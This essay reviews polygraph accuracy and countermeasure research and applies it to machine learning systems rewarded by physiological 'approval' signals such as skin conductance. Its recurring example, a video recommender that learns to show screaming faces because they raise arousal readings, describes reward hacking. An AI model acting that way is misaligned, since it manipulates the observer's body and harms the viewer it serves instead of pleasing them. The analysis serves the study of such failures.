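# What Polygraph Countermeasure Research Predicts About Optimizing Against Physiological Approval Signals

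## What is a physiological approval signal?

A physiological approval signal is a measurement of a person's body or brain that someone takes as a sign that the person approves of something. Market researchers use these measurements to judge how much people like an advertisement or product, a practice called neuromarketing, and engineers have begun to use them as feedback for machine learning systems. Much practical experience with the same measurements comes from the polygraph, or lie detector, whose examinees often have good reason to want a different reading.

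Suppose a system picks short videos for one viewer, who wears two electrodes on the fingers and a pulse sensor. After each video, the system compares the viewer's heart rate and skin conductance (how easily skin carries a small current; sweating raises it) with their values just before the video began. If the readings went up, the system receives a higher score. Over thousands of videos, training shifts the system toward the choices that earned high scores.

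The rule the system uses to choose the next video is its policy, and the score is its reward. The viewer is the observer, the person whose responses supply the reward. The designer wanted videos that the viewer likes, but no sensor measures liking, so the designer used a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer cares about.

Suppose one policy shows mostly comedy. The viewer's skin conductance rises by an average of 0.3 microsiemens per video, and the viewer rates the evening 7 out of 10. Another policy cuts to a screaming face every few seconds. Conductance rises by 0.8 microsiemens, and the viewer rates the evening 2 out of 10. Training on skin conductance favors the second policy, which is an example of reward hacking, or earning high reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose.

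There are stricter definitions, and they don't quite agree. Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) restates it, that a proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Comedy and screams are such a pair, so the matter is settled at once. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose 2024 definition appears in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary "reference" policy. Hacking occurs if the policy that is best by the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy did:

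J_true(best policy by the proxy) < J_true(reference policy)

If a random selection of videos would have earned a rating of 5, the screaming policy, rated 2, counts as hacking. A policy rated 6 would not, even though comedy would have pleased the viewer more. Under the first definition, a single bad pair disqualifies a proxy, even if training might never reach that pair, so the second definition is probably more useful for judging an actual system. It also fits how people choose bodily signals, which is by noticing that a reading correlates with what people say they like in ordinary viewing.

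Similar systems exist. *EE-Motion* (Roccotelli, Aghilar and colleagues, 2026) uses brain recordings to steer live music recommendations, and *Personalizing Exposure Therapy via Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger, 2025) adjusts virtual spiders according to a person's skin conductance. The second paper rewards its system for reaching a set level rather than for continually raising the reading. More importantly, it interprets a rise in skin conductance as anxiety.

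### What the sensors pick up

Skin conductance depends on the eccrine sweat glands, which are densest on the palms and soles. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of scientists for the US government, compares these glands to variable resistors wired in parallel, because each active gland opens another path for the current and the conductances add up. It therefore matters that the instrument displays conductance and not resistance, since the change in resistance also depends on a person's resting level. If the same burst of sweating adds 1 microsiemens in two people, one resting at 2 microsiemens and the other at 10, resistance falls by about 167 kilohms in the first person and about 9 kilohms in the second.

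The signal has a baseline that drifts over minutes, with quick responses on top of it. Researchers usually look for a response within a few seconds of the event; *Affective polarization of space under imminent physical threat* uses a window of 1 to 3 seconds. After its peak, a response takes 2 to 10 seconds to lose half its height. The video system could therefore roughly link a response to a scene, but not to one of several cuts in quick succession.

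Many things besides approval can change the reading. *Native and non-native language contexts differently modulate mood-driven electrodermal activity* lists attention, mental effort and habituation (the fading of a response when a stimulus repeats) alongside emotional arousal, and sweating also regulates body temperature. A warm room or hard-to-follow subtitles could therefore change the reading. The National Research Council concluded that because so many stimuli can produce a skin conductance response, the psychological cause of any one response is hard to isolate.

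The sympathetic branch of the nervous system speeds the heart up and the parasympathetic branch slows it down, but only the sympathetic branch controls the sweat glands. Parasympathetic effects on the heart begin within milliseconds, while sympathetic effects take seconds, according to *Perceiving blocks of emotional pictures and sounds*. A faster pulse can come from more sympathetic activity, less parasympathetic activity or both, and National Research Council reviewers found that people differ in which of these they show under stress. Standing up or expecting something unpleasant also changes the pulse.

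If the video system's reward adds the rise in heart rate to the rise in skin conductance, it combines two numbers that often move in opposite directions. When a person notices something new or personally important, the heart typically slows for 1 to 5 seconds while skin conductance rises, as Ben-Shakhar (2012) explains in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*. In the experiment of *Perceiving blocks of emotional pictures and sounds*, more arousing material also raised skin conductance and lowered heart rate. In general, autonomic responses, which are largely involuntary changes in heart rate, sweating, blood vessels or breathing, correlate only weakly with one another.

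Respiration differs from the other signals because people can change it at will. Bands around the chest and abdomen record how fast and how deeply a person breathes. A breath at rest takes several seconds, so a change of pace takes a breath or two to appear. Talking and laughing alter the record. Breathing also affects heart rate and skin conductance, so polygraph examiners need the breathing record partly to check the other channels.

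Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the summed voltage of large groups of nerve cells. It tracks changes from one millisecond to the next, but the electrodes also pick up voltages from blinks and jaw muscles. One EEG response, the error-related potential, has already served as feedback for learning agents. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) describes it as an involuntary response that occurs when a person perceives an unexpected error. Because it depends on what the person perceives, it should be absent when they miss an error and may well occur when a correct action looks wrong to them.

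Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the oxygen in the brain's blood, which changes when nerve cells in a region become more active. The blood response peaks about five seconds after the activity, so fMRI is far better at locating the activity than at timing it. Head movement disturbs the images, and breathing changes the blood signal directly.

### Arousal is not valence

Psychologists commonly describe feelings by their arousal, which is how activated a person is, and their valence, which is whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. Delight and terror are both high in arousal but opposite in valence. Approval, in any ordinary sense, concerns valence.

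*Psychophysiological Response Patterns to Affective Film Stimuli* (Bos, Jentgens and colleagues, 2013) tested whether common bodily measures can distinguish valence from arousal. Thirty-five students watched film clips of about a minute each while sensors recorded their skin conductance, heart rate and startle reflex. The frightening clips in the main analysis came from *Cujo* and *The Silence of the Lambs*. Other clips showed a World Cup football match and an Olympic race, erotic scenes, or dull outdoor footage. The students rated the sport as the most pleasant and the frightening clips as the least. A measure that follows valence should rise or fall steadily from pleasant through neutral to unpleasant clips, while one that follows arousal should be high for both pleasant and unpleasant clips and low for neutral ones.

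Skin conductance followed arousal, but neither it nor heart rate distinguished the pleasant films from the unpleasant ones. The startle reflex did. The researchers measured it by playing a sudden 104-decibel noise during each clip and recording the eye muscle's reaction. Valence can therefore be measured from the body, but few viewers would tolerate these noises throughout an evening of videos.

In *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, people's ratings of arousal and valence each predicted skin conductance when analyzed separately, but neither did when they were analyzed together. The ratings overlapped too much to tell which was responsible. Heart rate did follow valence, slowing more for unpleasant material and speeding up somewhat for pleasant material, which disagrees with Bos and colleagues. Perhaps heart rate carries a little information about pleasantness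 in some settings. That would help the video system somewhat, but its designer would have to separate this effect from the slowing caused by attention and the changes caused by posture and breathing.

More elaborate measurement has not solved this problem. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* cites a meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues that failed to confirm a distinct bodily pattern for each emotion. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* describes an analysis of many brain-scanning studies in which every area active in one emotion was also active in at least one other. According to *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, the amygdala, popularly considered the seat of fear, is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. That paper instead looks for patterns spread over many brain networks, which may distinguish emotions better than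 single regions do.

The National Research Council traced the trouble to the direction of the inference. An experiment shows how often a response occurs given a mental state, but the user of a test wants to know how likely the state is given the response. For approval the relation is:

P(approval given a rise) = P(rise given approval) × P(approval) / P(rise)

Some invented numbers illustrate this for the video system. If a viewer enjoys half of an ordinary selection, and the reading rises for 80% of the videos they enjoy and 30% of the others, then a rise signals enjoyment about 73% of the time. Suppose training then replaces most of the selection with startling videos, so that the viewer enjoys only 10% of the selection. If the reading still rises for 80% of the videos they enjoy but now rises for 90% of the others, a rise signals enjoyment only about 9% of the time. The sensor and the viewer's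 body are the same, but the policy has changed the mixture of causes behind the readings and so removed the correlation that justified using them as a proxy.

### How the polygraph uses the same measurements

A polygraph typically records respiration, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. Practitioners claim that certain responses are stronger during a lie than at other times, not that the instrument measures lying directly. The test formats are meant to make that comparison fair.

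US law enforcement prefers a polygraph format called the comparison question test. It begins with an interview, which may last from half an hour to two hours or more, in which the examiner goes over the questions with the examinee. The examiner often includes a demonstration to strengthen the examinee's belief in the test. The examinee picks a playing card and then denies having picked each card in turn, and the examiner uses the chart to show that the instrument can catch the lie.

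The examiner then asks a series of questions with the sensors attached. Relevant questions concern the matter at issue, such as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?" Comparison questions, such as "Have you ever stolen anything?", are broader and cover things most people have done. The examiner sets these up so that even an innocent person will probably say no while lying or at least feeling uneasy. In a variant, the examiner tells the examinee to answer them falsely. The theory predicts that an innocent person will react more to the comparison questions and a guilty person more to the relevant ones.

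In the numerical versions that the National Research Council describes, a scorer compares the responses to relevant and comparison questions, rates each bodily measure on a seven-point scale, and adds the ratings across questions and repetitions. Fixed thresholds convert the total into a verdict, which may be inconclusive. The method assumes that an honest examinee will react more strongly to the comparison questions, which is doubtful. The National Research Council gives the example of a weapons scientist who has done nothing wrong but might still react more to a question about espionage than to one about petty theft. According to Ben-Shakhar, most researchers now think the comparison question test lacks a scientific foundation.

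The concealed information test, which the psychologist David Lykken devised in 1959, is designed to detect recognition rather than lying. The examiner needs details of the event that only investigators and people who were there could know. For each detail, the examiner writes a multiple-choice question with one true answer and, usually, four false but equally plausible ones. In a burglary case, the question might be where the burglar got in, with a kitchen door, a bathroom window and a balcony among the options. The examinee hears each option and normally says no to all of them.

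To someone who knows the answer, the true option stands out and produces a stronger orienting response, which is the body's reaction to anything new or significant. The person sweats more, their heart slows and their breathing becomes shallower. To someone who does not know the answer, all five options are alike, so the strongest response has a one in five chance of falling on the true one. The probability of this happening by chance on five questions in a row is (1/5)^5, or about 0.0003. This calculation holds only if the true answers have not leaked to innocent people. A positive result shows that the person knows the answers, but that person could be a witness rather than the burglar.

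Both tests score the difference between responses rather than their absolute size. According to the National Research Council, people vary so much in how they sweat and how their hearts react that the absolute size of a response cannot be a valid indicator of truthfulness. A nervous examinee may respond strongly to everything, and subtracting one response from another is supposed to cancel that out. The video system also subtracts, but only the signal just before the video from the signal that follows, which corrects for the viewer's resting level. It does not compare an enjoyable video with an equally exciting one that the viewer hates, which is the comparison relevant to approval.

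Subtracting one response from another does not protect a polygraph test from an examinee who can change one of them. Examiners and researchers have therefore spent decades studying countermeasures, which are deliberate attempts to alter the result. An examinee alters their own body's responses and knows why. A policy rewarded for bodily readings would act on an observer's body through what it shows or does to them, and training would favor any action that moved the readings. The question is whether experience with people who alter these signals suggests that such a policy would learn to do things the observer approves of, or only to produce the response.

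## How accurate is a polygraph when nobody tries to defeat it?

A countermeasure matters only if the polygraph would have worked without it. The National Research Council produced the best-known estimate of the polygraph's accuracy. Its committee reviewed research on the validity and reliability of polygraph tests, particularly for screening employees in security posts. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what its users think it measures. The committee concentrated on validity because a test can be consistently wrong.

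The US Department of Energy was then using the polygraph to screen its laboratory staff for spies and saboteurs. But nearly all the research was about specific events, typically mock crimes, so the committee had to judge screening largely from those studies.

The committee found 194 separate studies and kept the 57 that met six minimum standards. A study had to describe its procedure well enough for others to repeat it, include both guilty and innocent people, and report enough numbers to estimate accuracy. The researchers had to establish who was guilty independently of the test, and whoever scored the charts could not know the answer. Experimenters also had to use a suitable method to assign people to the guilty or innocent group. The committee thought relatively few of the 57 reached the quality that US science agencies normally require for funding.

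### The accuracy index

An examiner who lowers the threshold for failing catches more liars but also accuses more honest people. The accuracy index summarizes performance over all thresholds as the area under a curve that plots the share of liars caught against the share of honest people accused. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person's. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.0.

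In laboratory studies, some participants typically commit a mock crime and then deny it, while others are innocent. The National Research Council drew 52 datasets from such studies, covering 3,099 examinations. The median accuracy index was 0.86, and the middle half of the datasets fell between 0.81 and 0.91. At an index of 0.86, if one guilty and one innocent participant were chosen at random, the innocent one would score as more deceptive about one time in seven.

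At thresholds that misclassified about 10% of honest participants as liars, the polygraph caught 43% of the liars in some studies and all of them in others. Small samples explain part of this variation, but probably not all of it. The median dataset had only 48 people. The committee found that test format, funding source and year explained little of the variation. Concealed information tests had a median of 0.88 and comparison question tests 0.85, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy was no higher in newer studies than in older ones.

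Only seven studies of real investigations met the committee's standards. They covered 582 tests, and their index values ranged from 0.711 to 0.999, with a median of 0.89. None of the laboratory or field figures describes examinees trained in countermeasures, which the committee considered a potentially serious threat.

The committee warned against reading the index as the percentage of correct results, which also depends on the threshold and on how many examinees are lying. The forensic psychiatrist Don Grubin nevertheless summarized the committee's finding as an accuracy of 80 to 90% in CREST's *The Polygraph*, a podcast debate from a British security research center.

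### Why the figures are probably too high

The committee believed these figures overstate the polygraph's accuracy in ordinary use, but it lacked the evidence to say by how much. It compared the polygraph with medical tests, which usually perform worse in general use than in their first evaluations. Laboratory researchers tend to have better-maintained equipment and more skilled examiners than police forces. They also test people immediately after a clear-cut event, before their memories of it or feelings about it have faded.

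Practitioners often argue that laboratory studies underestimate accuracy because the participants have little to lose. High stakes might strengthen a liar's response to the relevant questions, but they might also strengthen the response of an honest person who fears a false accusation. The committee found neither a compelling theory nor clear evidence for the practitioners' view.

Field studies have realistic stakes, but it is much harder to know who was lying. Researchers often rely on confessions, which the polygraph result may have helped to produce. The National Research Council illustrates the problem with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 (67%) fail the test and 100 pass. Police and suspects both believe in the polygraph, so 30% of those who failed confess (60 people), compared with 10% of those who passed (10 people). A researcher who studies only the suspects who confessed will find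 that 60 of 70 failed, and will report that the test catches 86% of guilty people.

Examiners also usually know something about the case beforehand. Aldert Vrij, a psychologist and Grubin's opponent in the CREST debate, argues that an examiner who thinks a suspect is guilty will emphasize the relevant questions, which makes the suspect more likely to fail. Blind scoring by a second examiner does not solve this, because the first examiner's expectations may already have affected the suspect's bodily responses.

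The committee found another bias in three Defense Department studies that simulated screening. When an honest participant failed, the examiner could look for an innocent explanation, and the researchers removed some of these participants from the study. Nobody looked for such explanations when liars failed. The removals may have hidden false positives and so inflated the accuracy index, which one of the three studies reported as 0.90.

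Ground truth, meaning the right answer known independently of the test, is harder to establish for a physiological approval signal than for a polygraph. A polygraph researcher can at least instruct half the participants to commit a mock theft. Viewers can't like a video on instruction, so the designer of a video system has to rely on their ratings or choices, which are imperfect evidence of liking.

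### Why better instruments would help only a little

According to the National Research Council, a polygraph result depends on a chain of assumptions. Lying about the relevant question must cause a psychological state that the comparison questions do not cause. That state must produce a particular bodily response, which the instrument must record and the scoring method must detect. Finally, factors unrelated to lying must not produce the same result.

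The committee's main theoretical objection is to this last assumption. Someone who lies may well fear being caught, and this fear affects sweating and the heart. But an honest person who senses the examiner's suspicion can feel the same fear, and some evidence suggests that honest members of stigmatized groups may respond the same way. The committee concluded that almost a century of research gave little reason to expect extremely high accuracy, and that further work on technique and interpretation would bring "only modest improvements".

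Better electrodes would likewise measure the viewer's sweating more precisely, but training would still make the video system favor the screaming faces over the comedy.

Improved scoring has a similar limit. *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm* (2025) proposes replacing the linear formulas of traditional scoring software with a neural network, on the grounds that bodily signals do not follow linear rules. This might well extract more information from a chart, but no formula can separate a frightened liar from a frightened honest person if both produce the same chart. According to *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (2026), the most important criticism of the polygraph is that tests such as the comparison question test lack a robust theory.

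### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Screening is also difficult because spies are rare. The National Research Council imagined an agency testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the committee thought the polygraph could achieve. The agency can choose a "suspicious" threshold, which catches most spies, or a "friendly" one, which accuses few loyal employees.

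| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |

With the friendly threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but an agency would classify about 99.9% correctly if it passed everyone without testing them.

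At the suspicious threshold, the test detects 80% of spies and wrongly flags 16% of loyal employees. In many studies, about half the examinees are guilty. If half of the 10,000 employees were spies, the test would flag 4,000 spies and about 800 loyal employees, so five out of six people who failed would be guilty. The test distinguishes spies from loyal employees equally well however many spies there are, but someone who fails is much more likely to be a spy when spies are common. For the same reason, a rise in skin conductance became a poor sign of enjoyment once startling videos had filled the viewer's selection.

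Real screening is probably less accurate than the example assumes. The examiner does not know what an employee might be hiding, so has to ask general questions, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person. Honest employees may not be sure of the answer. In several simulations, examiners could not reliably tell which questions a person had answered falsely, even when they could tell that the person had lied. The committee found only one study of a real screening program, which covered 769 tests of applicants for airport security jobs. That study had an index of 0.81 and did not meet the committee's minimum standards.

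The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on it in screening employees. If an agency used it anyway, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, and no one should lose a job because of the test alone. Doctors treat imperfect screening tests in much the same way, but they can usually follow up with a more accurate test, and agencies have no such test. At the suspicious threshold, an agency would have to investigate about 200 people for each spy it found.

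Passing is not very reassuring either. The National Research Council worried that officials who trusted the polygraph too much would relax other precautions. It accepted that polygraph tests might deter wrongdoing and prompt admissions, but these benefits depend on what people believe about the machine. It found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is real.

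Its advice about failed tests is hard to apply to a machine that learns from bodily readings. An investigator can find out why an employee failed before anyone acts on the result, but in the video system each reading changes the policy without anyone checking whether the viewer was delighted or alarmed.

### The dispute since 2003

Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed the fifteen years of research after the National Research Council's 2003 report and concluded that the Council's judgment still stood. In their view, the quality of the research had changed little. The comparison question test does better than chance, but its error rate is unknown, and supporters are wrong to cite the 2003 report as evidence that it is 90% accurate.

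Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) reached a more favorable assessment in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*. They combined 138 datasets, 59 of which had appeared too late for the National Research Council to use. They coded each examinee as guilty (−1) or innocent (1) and each result as deceptive (−1), inconclusive (0) or truthful (1), then correlated the two. The average correlation was 0.69, which they converted to an accuracy index of 0.91. In eleven studies near the median, 86% of decisions were correct, excluding inconclusive results. People who try to detect lies without an instrument are right about 54% of the time.

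Honts and Handler disclose that they both work as polygraph examiners and that Handler edits a polygraph journal. Ben-Shakhar has done much of the research on the rival concealed information test. The two sides' numbers are still fairly close. Both accept that the comparison question test does better than chance, and an index of 0.91 is at the top of the middle half of the values that the National Research Council reported. They disagree mainly about whether such numbers describe real investigations.

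Honts and colleagues found a higher correlation in field studies (0.76) than in experiments (0.64). They attribute this to motivation, since people with more to lose should pay closer attention to the questions that threaten them. But field studies' reliance on confessions would also raise their correlation. In the experiments, where the researchers knew the truth, the correlation was 0.61 without an incentive and 0.66 with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The case for motivation therefore depends mostly on the comparison with field studies, where critics expect a bias.

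Iacono described an extreme version of this bias in 1991, in a thought experiment in which a useless test appears highly accurate. Suppose the polygraph is no better than a coin toss, and police interrogate only suspects who fail. Of 100 guilty suspects, 50 fail and perhaps 10 of those confess. All 10 who confessed had failed the test, so in a study that uses confessions to confirm guilt, the test appears to catch every guilty person. Innocent suspects can enter the study if someone else confesses to the crime, which is more likely if they passed, because police then keep looking for another suspect.

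Honts and Thurber replied in *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019) that Iacono seemed to have worked backward from the conclusion he wanted. Real investigations are surely less tidy than the thought experiment, and a less extreme selection of cases would produce a smaller error. But Honts and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all field studies use confessions to decide who was guilty, and they call the similarity of the studies' methods disturbing.

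Honts and colleagues' best evidence against a large bias comes from two field studies that tested people in pairs and used a different method to establish guilt. These found correlations of 0.72 and 0.80, about as high as the other studies. If confessions produced most of the apparent accuracy, the correlations should have been lower. But there are only two such studies, and researchers dispute the method. Honts and colleagues also point out that correct accusations outnumbered false ones in each of 42 peer-reviewed field studies. This is less persuasive, because a bias shared by the studies would push all their results in the same direction.

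The camps also disagree about whether the lack of a theory matters. Honts and colleagues compare the polygraph to aspirin, which doctors used for decades without fully understanding how it works. In the CREST debate, Vrij compared it to an airport scanner and argued that no one should fly if the operators do not know which dangerous materials the scanner can detect. Aspirin is a fair comparison for ordinary examinees in familiar situations, where good accuracy figures might be enough. But those figures reveal little about how the test performs on people who are trying to produce a false result. The scanner is a better comparison for that group, and a theory would help examiners predict what could go wrong.

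Neither side defends every use of the test. Honts and colleagues criticize the FBI for treating inconclusive results as signs of deception. An earlier analysis by Honts found that only 17% of innocent people who take the FBI's test avoid interrogation. The choice of threshold can lead to very poor outcomes for honest people, however accurate the underlying measurements are.

### Software trained on examiners' opinions

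Recent machine learning work on the polygraph has the same ground-truth problem. Asonov, Krylov and colleagues (2023), in *Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph*, trained a model on 2,094 screenings at Sberbank, a large Russian bank. For each screening they had the bodily recordings and the examiner's conclusion, but no independent record of whether the employee or applicant had lied. The model learned to predict the examiner's conclusion. When the model and the examiner disagreed, a second examiner would review the case.

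The basic model had an accuracy index of 0.75, which, as the researchers acknowledge, measures how well it mimics examiners. Some of the information that helped it do so had little to do with lying. Adding the weather on the day of the test improved its predictions, perhaps partly because the weather indicated the city, and the share of people judged deceptive differed between cities. Adding the examiner's identity also helped. The researchers left both out of the version intended for use.

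Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2024), in *Polygraph-based deception detection and machine learning. Combining the worst of both worlds?*, objected to training on human judgments instead of known truth. Asonov and colleagues answered that they had found 30 problematic conclusions, corrected them and retrained the model. Kotsoglou and Biedermann replied in *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research* (2024) that a reviewer who changes another examiner's conclusion only substitutes one opinion for another, and that such data are "adjusted" at best.

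The objection is less damaging to the tool's stated purpose of finding careless examiners, since a bank can reasonably review unusual conclusions. Asonov and colleagues also say that their results do not justify polygraph screening. But they assume that examiners make too few errors for the model to learn them, and they cannot check this without an independent record of who lied. Occasional slips might average out over 2,094 screenings, but an error that most examiners share would not. If examiners regularly mistake nervousness for lying, the model will learn to do the same, and this will raise its measured accuracy.

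## How far can people change their own polygraph results?

A polygraph examiner looks for incriminating responses that are stronger than the comparison responses. An examinee who wants to pass can therefore strengthen the comparison responses without changing the incriminating ones. On the comparison question test, this means reacting more strongly to the broad questions about past misdeeds than to the questions about the crime.

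Call the average response to the comparison questions C and the average response to the relevant questions R. The score is then

S = C − R

A clearly positive score counts as truthful and a clearly negative one as deceptive. The score is C − R, where C is the response to the comparison questions and R is the response to the relevant questions. If the examinee is tense throughout and every response grows by the same amount k, the score doesn't change, because (C + k) − (R + k) = C − R. If only the comparison responses grow, the score rises by k. A sedative that halves every response also halves the score, which may turn a failure into an inconclusive result but can't turn a negative score into a positive one. Actual scorers rate each difference on a short scale, which limits how much an examinee can gain from any one question, but the same reasoning applies.

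In theory, the concealed information test is easier to defeat. An innocent person's responses to the true option and the false ones don't consistently differ, so someone who knows the answer only has to obscure the difference in their own responses, not reverse it. For this reason, Honts and Hodes (1983), in *The Detection of Physical Countermeasures*, considered it more vulnerable than the other test to anything that changes the body's responses throughout the session.

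### Physical, mental and chemical countermeasures

The National Research Council sorted countermeasures into three main classes. Physical countermeasures include muscle tension, pain and altered breathing, and mental ones include relaxation, emotional imagery, counting and distraction. The third class is drugs and alcohol, which people take to dampen their responses. A drug affects every response in the session, but a person can use a physical or mental countermeasure on a single question and so change the difference between responses, which is what the examiner scores.

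Experiments with drugs have mostly found no effect. In 1981 Waid and colleagues gave the tranquilizer meprobamate to some participants in a concealed information test. Only 3 of the 11 guilty participants who took it looked deceptive, according to *Factors Affecting Polygraph Examination Validity* (1983), part of a review by the US Office of Technology Assessment. Iacono and colleagues tried the same dose in 1992, with a different mock crime, and found no effect. Diazepam (Valium) and the heart drug propranolol had no significant effect either. The National Research Council thought the evidence pointed to little or no effect, but considered a firm conclusion premature because there were few studies and none had compared doses. The failures are still fairly informative because these experiments used the concealed information test, where a drug that dampens physiological responses in general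 should have its best chance of working.

Hypnosis has done no better. In a 1991 experiment by Timm, a suggestion planted under hypnosis did not help people pass.

### What a few minutes of coaching achieved

David Lykken, who devised the concealed information test, suggested in 1981 that half of guilty examinees could beat the comparison question test if they understood its theory and had some training in a simple physical technique. Charles Honts and Robert Hodes tested the idea.

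Their first experiment had 48 students. Twelve were innocent, and 36 committed a mock crime by stealing an examination paper from a desk. An assistant explained the test to 24 of the thieves and coached each of them in one of two physical techniques for at most 15 minutes. Every student could earn double course credit by passing. Honts and Hodes report that the examiner was right about 52% of the students, wrong about 6% and undecided about 42%, and that the coaching made no significant difference to the verdicts or the scores. Honts's thesis, *The effects of simple physical countermeasures on the physiological detection of deception* (1982), describes a small effect on the pulse in the finger and suggests that the test is robust. But with so many inconclusive results, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

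In the second experiment, some of the guilty participants used both techniques together, and 42% of them passed, excluding inconclusive results. A 1985 paper by Honts, Hodes and David Raskin appears to cover these two experiments. The Office of Technology Assessment described both experiments as successes for the examinees, which does not fit Honts and Hodes's account of the first.

Honts, Raskin and John Kircher published another experiment on physical countermeasures in 1987. The same government review contains what is probably an early account of it, in which 78% of coached liars appeared truthful, the highest false negative rate in the series.

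Honts, Raskin and Kircher then ran a larger experiment, reported in *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests* (1994). An examiner who used field techniques tested 120 people from the general community, of whom 20 were innocent and 100 were guilty of a mock crime. The researchers had trained 80 of the guilty participants in either a physical or a mental technique and left the other 20 untrained. About half of the trained participants passed, and the mental technique worked as well as the physical ones. The countermeasures were hard to detect, and their effect was strongest in the cardiovascular measures.

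*Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test* (Honts, Amato and Gordon, 2001) reviews the experiments of 1985 to 1996 and puts the success rate of trained examinees at about half. This average is close to Lykken's prediction, but the results ranged from no measurable effect to 78%. The 1994 figure is probably the best single estimate because it comes from 80 trained people.

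### An illustration

We can roughly estimate how a shift in liars' scores affects a test by assuming that the scores of liars and of honest people each follow a bell-shaped (normal) curve with the same spread, and that the accuracy index is 0.86, the median in the laboratory studies without countermeasures. The centers of the two curves are then √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.86), or about 1.53, standard deviations apart, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x.

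A threshold that fails 10% of honest people lies 1.28 standard deviations from their average. The share of liars it catches is

Φ(1.53 − 1.28) ≈ 0.60

Suppose that countermeasures move every liar's score one standard deviation toward the truthful side. The gap between the curves shrinks to 0.53, and the same threshold now catches

Φ(0.53 − 1.28) ≈ 0.23

If countermeasures shift liars' scores one standard deviation toward those of honest people, the share of liars caught falls from about 60% to about 23%, and the accuracy index falls to about 0.65. The examiner could catch 60% again by moving the threshold by the same amount, but would then fail about 39% of honest people instead of 10%. The size of the shift is an assumption, and a smaller shift would reduce accuracy less.

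### Information without practice

Since the 1980s, the public has been able to read about how polygraph tests work and how people try to beat them. Rovner (1986), in *The Accuracy of Physiological Detection of Deception for Subjects With Prior Knowledge*, tested whether such information is enough to beat the test. Half of his 72 male subjects stole a ring from a secretary's desk, and all 72 could earn $10 by appearing truthful.

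Before the test, 24 of the men waited for 40 minutes. Another 24 studied a booklet and a recording that explained the theory of the test, the responses examiners look for and a range of countermeasures. The remaining 24 received the same information and also took two practice tests, going over their charts with an experimenter after each one. Each group had 12 guilty and 12 innocent men. A scorer who did not know who was guilty then evaluated the charts from the real test.

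| Result of the real test | No information | Information only | Information and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 21 | 21 | 15 |
| Guilty men who passed | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Innocent men who failed | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Inconclusive | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Information alone changed none of these numbers, although it did teach men to tell the comparison questions from the relevant ones. Sixteen of the 24 men in the information group could do so, compared with 2 of the men who had just waited. Eight of the 12 guilty men in the information group tried some kind of countermeasure, and none of them passed.

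Three of the 12 guilty men who had practiced did pass. They used common tactics that failed for other participants, so it is hard to say what the practice had taught them. The average score of guilty men was −12.6 without information and −5.7 with information and practice. With only 12 men in each group, this difference was not statistically significant. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, which would reduce the share of liars caught in the illustration above from 60% to about 36%.

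The clearest effect was on the innocent men, whose average score fell from 18.1 without information to 5.6 with information and practice. Only one innocent man in the practice group said he had tried a countermeasure, so countermeasures can't explain the drop. Rovner had expected that knowing about the test might make the comparison questions less disturbing to innocent people and weaken the responses that would clear them. Information alone lowered their average only to 15.2, so perhaps the repetition caused most of the drop.

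Rovner offered a range of possible countermeasures and let each man choose. In at least the first Virginia experiment, Honts and colleagues assigned each person one technique, told them when to use it and made them demonstrate it to an assistant. The better results with coaching in the experiments by Honts and colleagues suggest that a specific, rehearsed technique helps more than a general understanding of the test. But Rovner's men saw their own charts after each practice attempt, which few examinees ever do. A machine rewarded according to bodily readings would get similar feedback after every action.

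### People who improvise

Most examinees have neither a coach nor a practice polygraph. Honts, Raskin and colleagues (1988) studied what such people try on their own in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception*, using 65 participants from four mock-crime experiments. Of the guilty participants, 60% said they had tried a countermeasure, usually relaxing or controlling their breathing. Independent evaluators classified 80% of all participants correctly and 3% incorrectly, and were undecided on 17%. The improvised countermeasures had no measurable effect on the results, and none of the guilty participants who tried them passed.

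Honts, Amato and Gordon repeated the exercise with 192 people, half of whom stole an envelope containing a dollar. About 90% of the thieves tried at least one countermeasure, but again this did not improve their scores. Acting skill does not seem to help either. In a 1980 experiment by Dawson, trained method actors tried to beat the comparison question test with mental imagery and failed.

There is a contrary anecdote from Lykken, who said that information he once gave an inmate in Ohio enabled several other inmates to beat tests given by prison officials. People with a lot to lose might make better use of written advice than volunteers who could win a dollar. But nobody ran a controlled comparison in that prison, and the inmates may have passed for other reasons.

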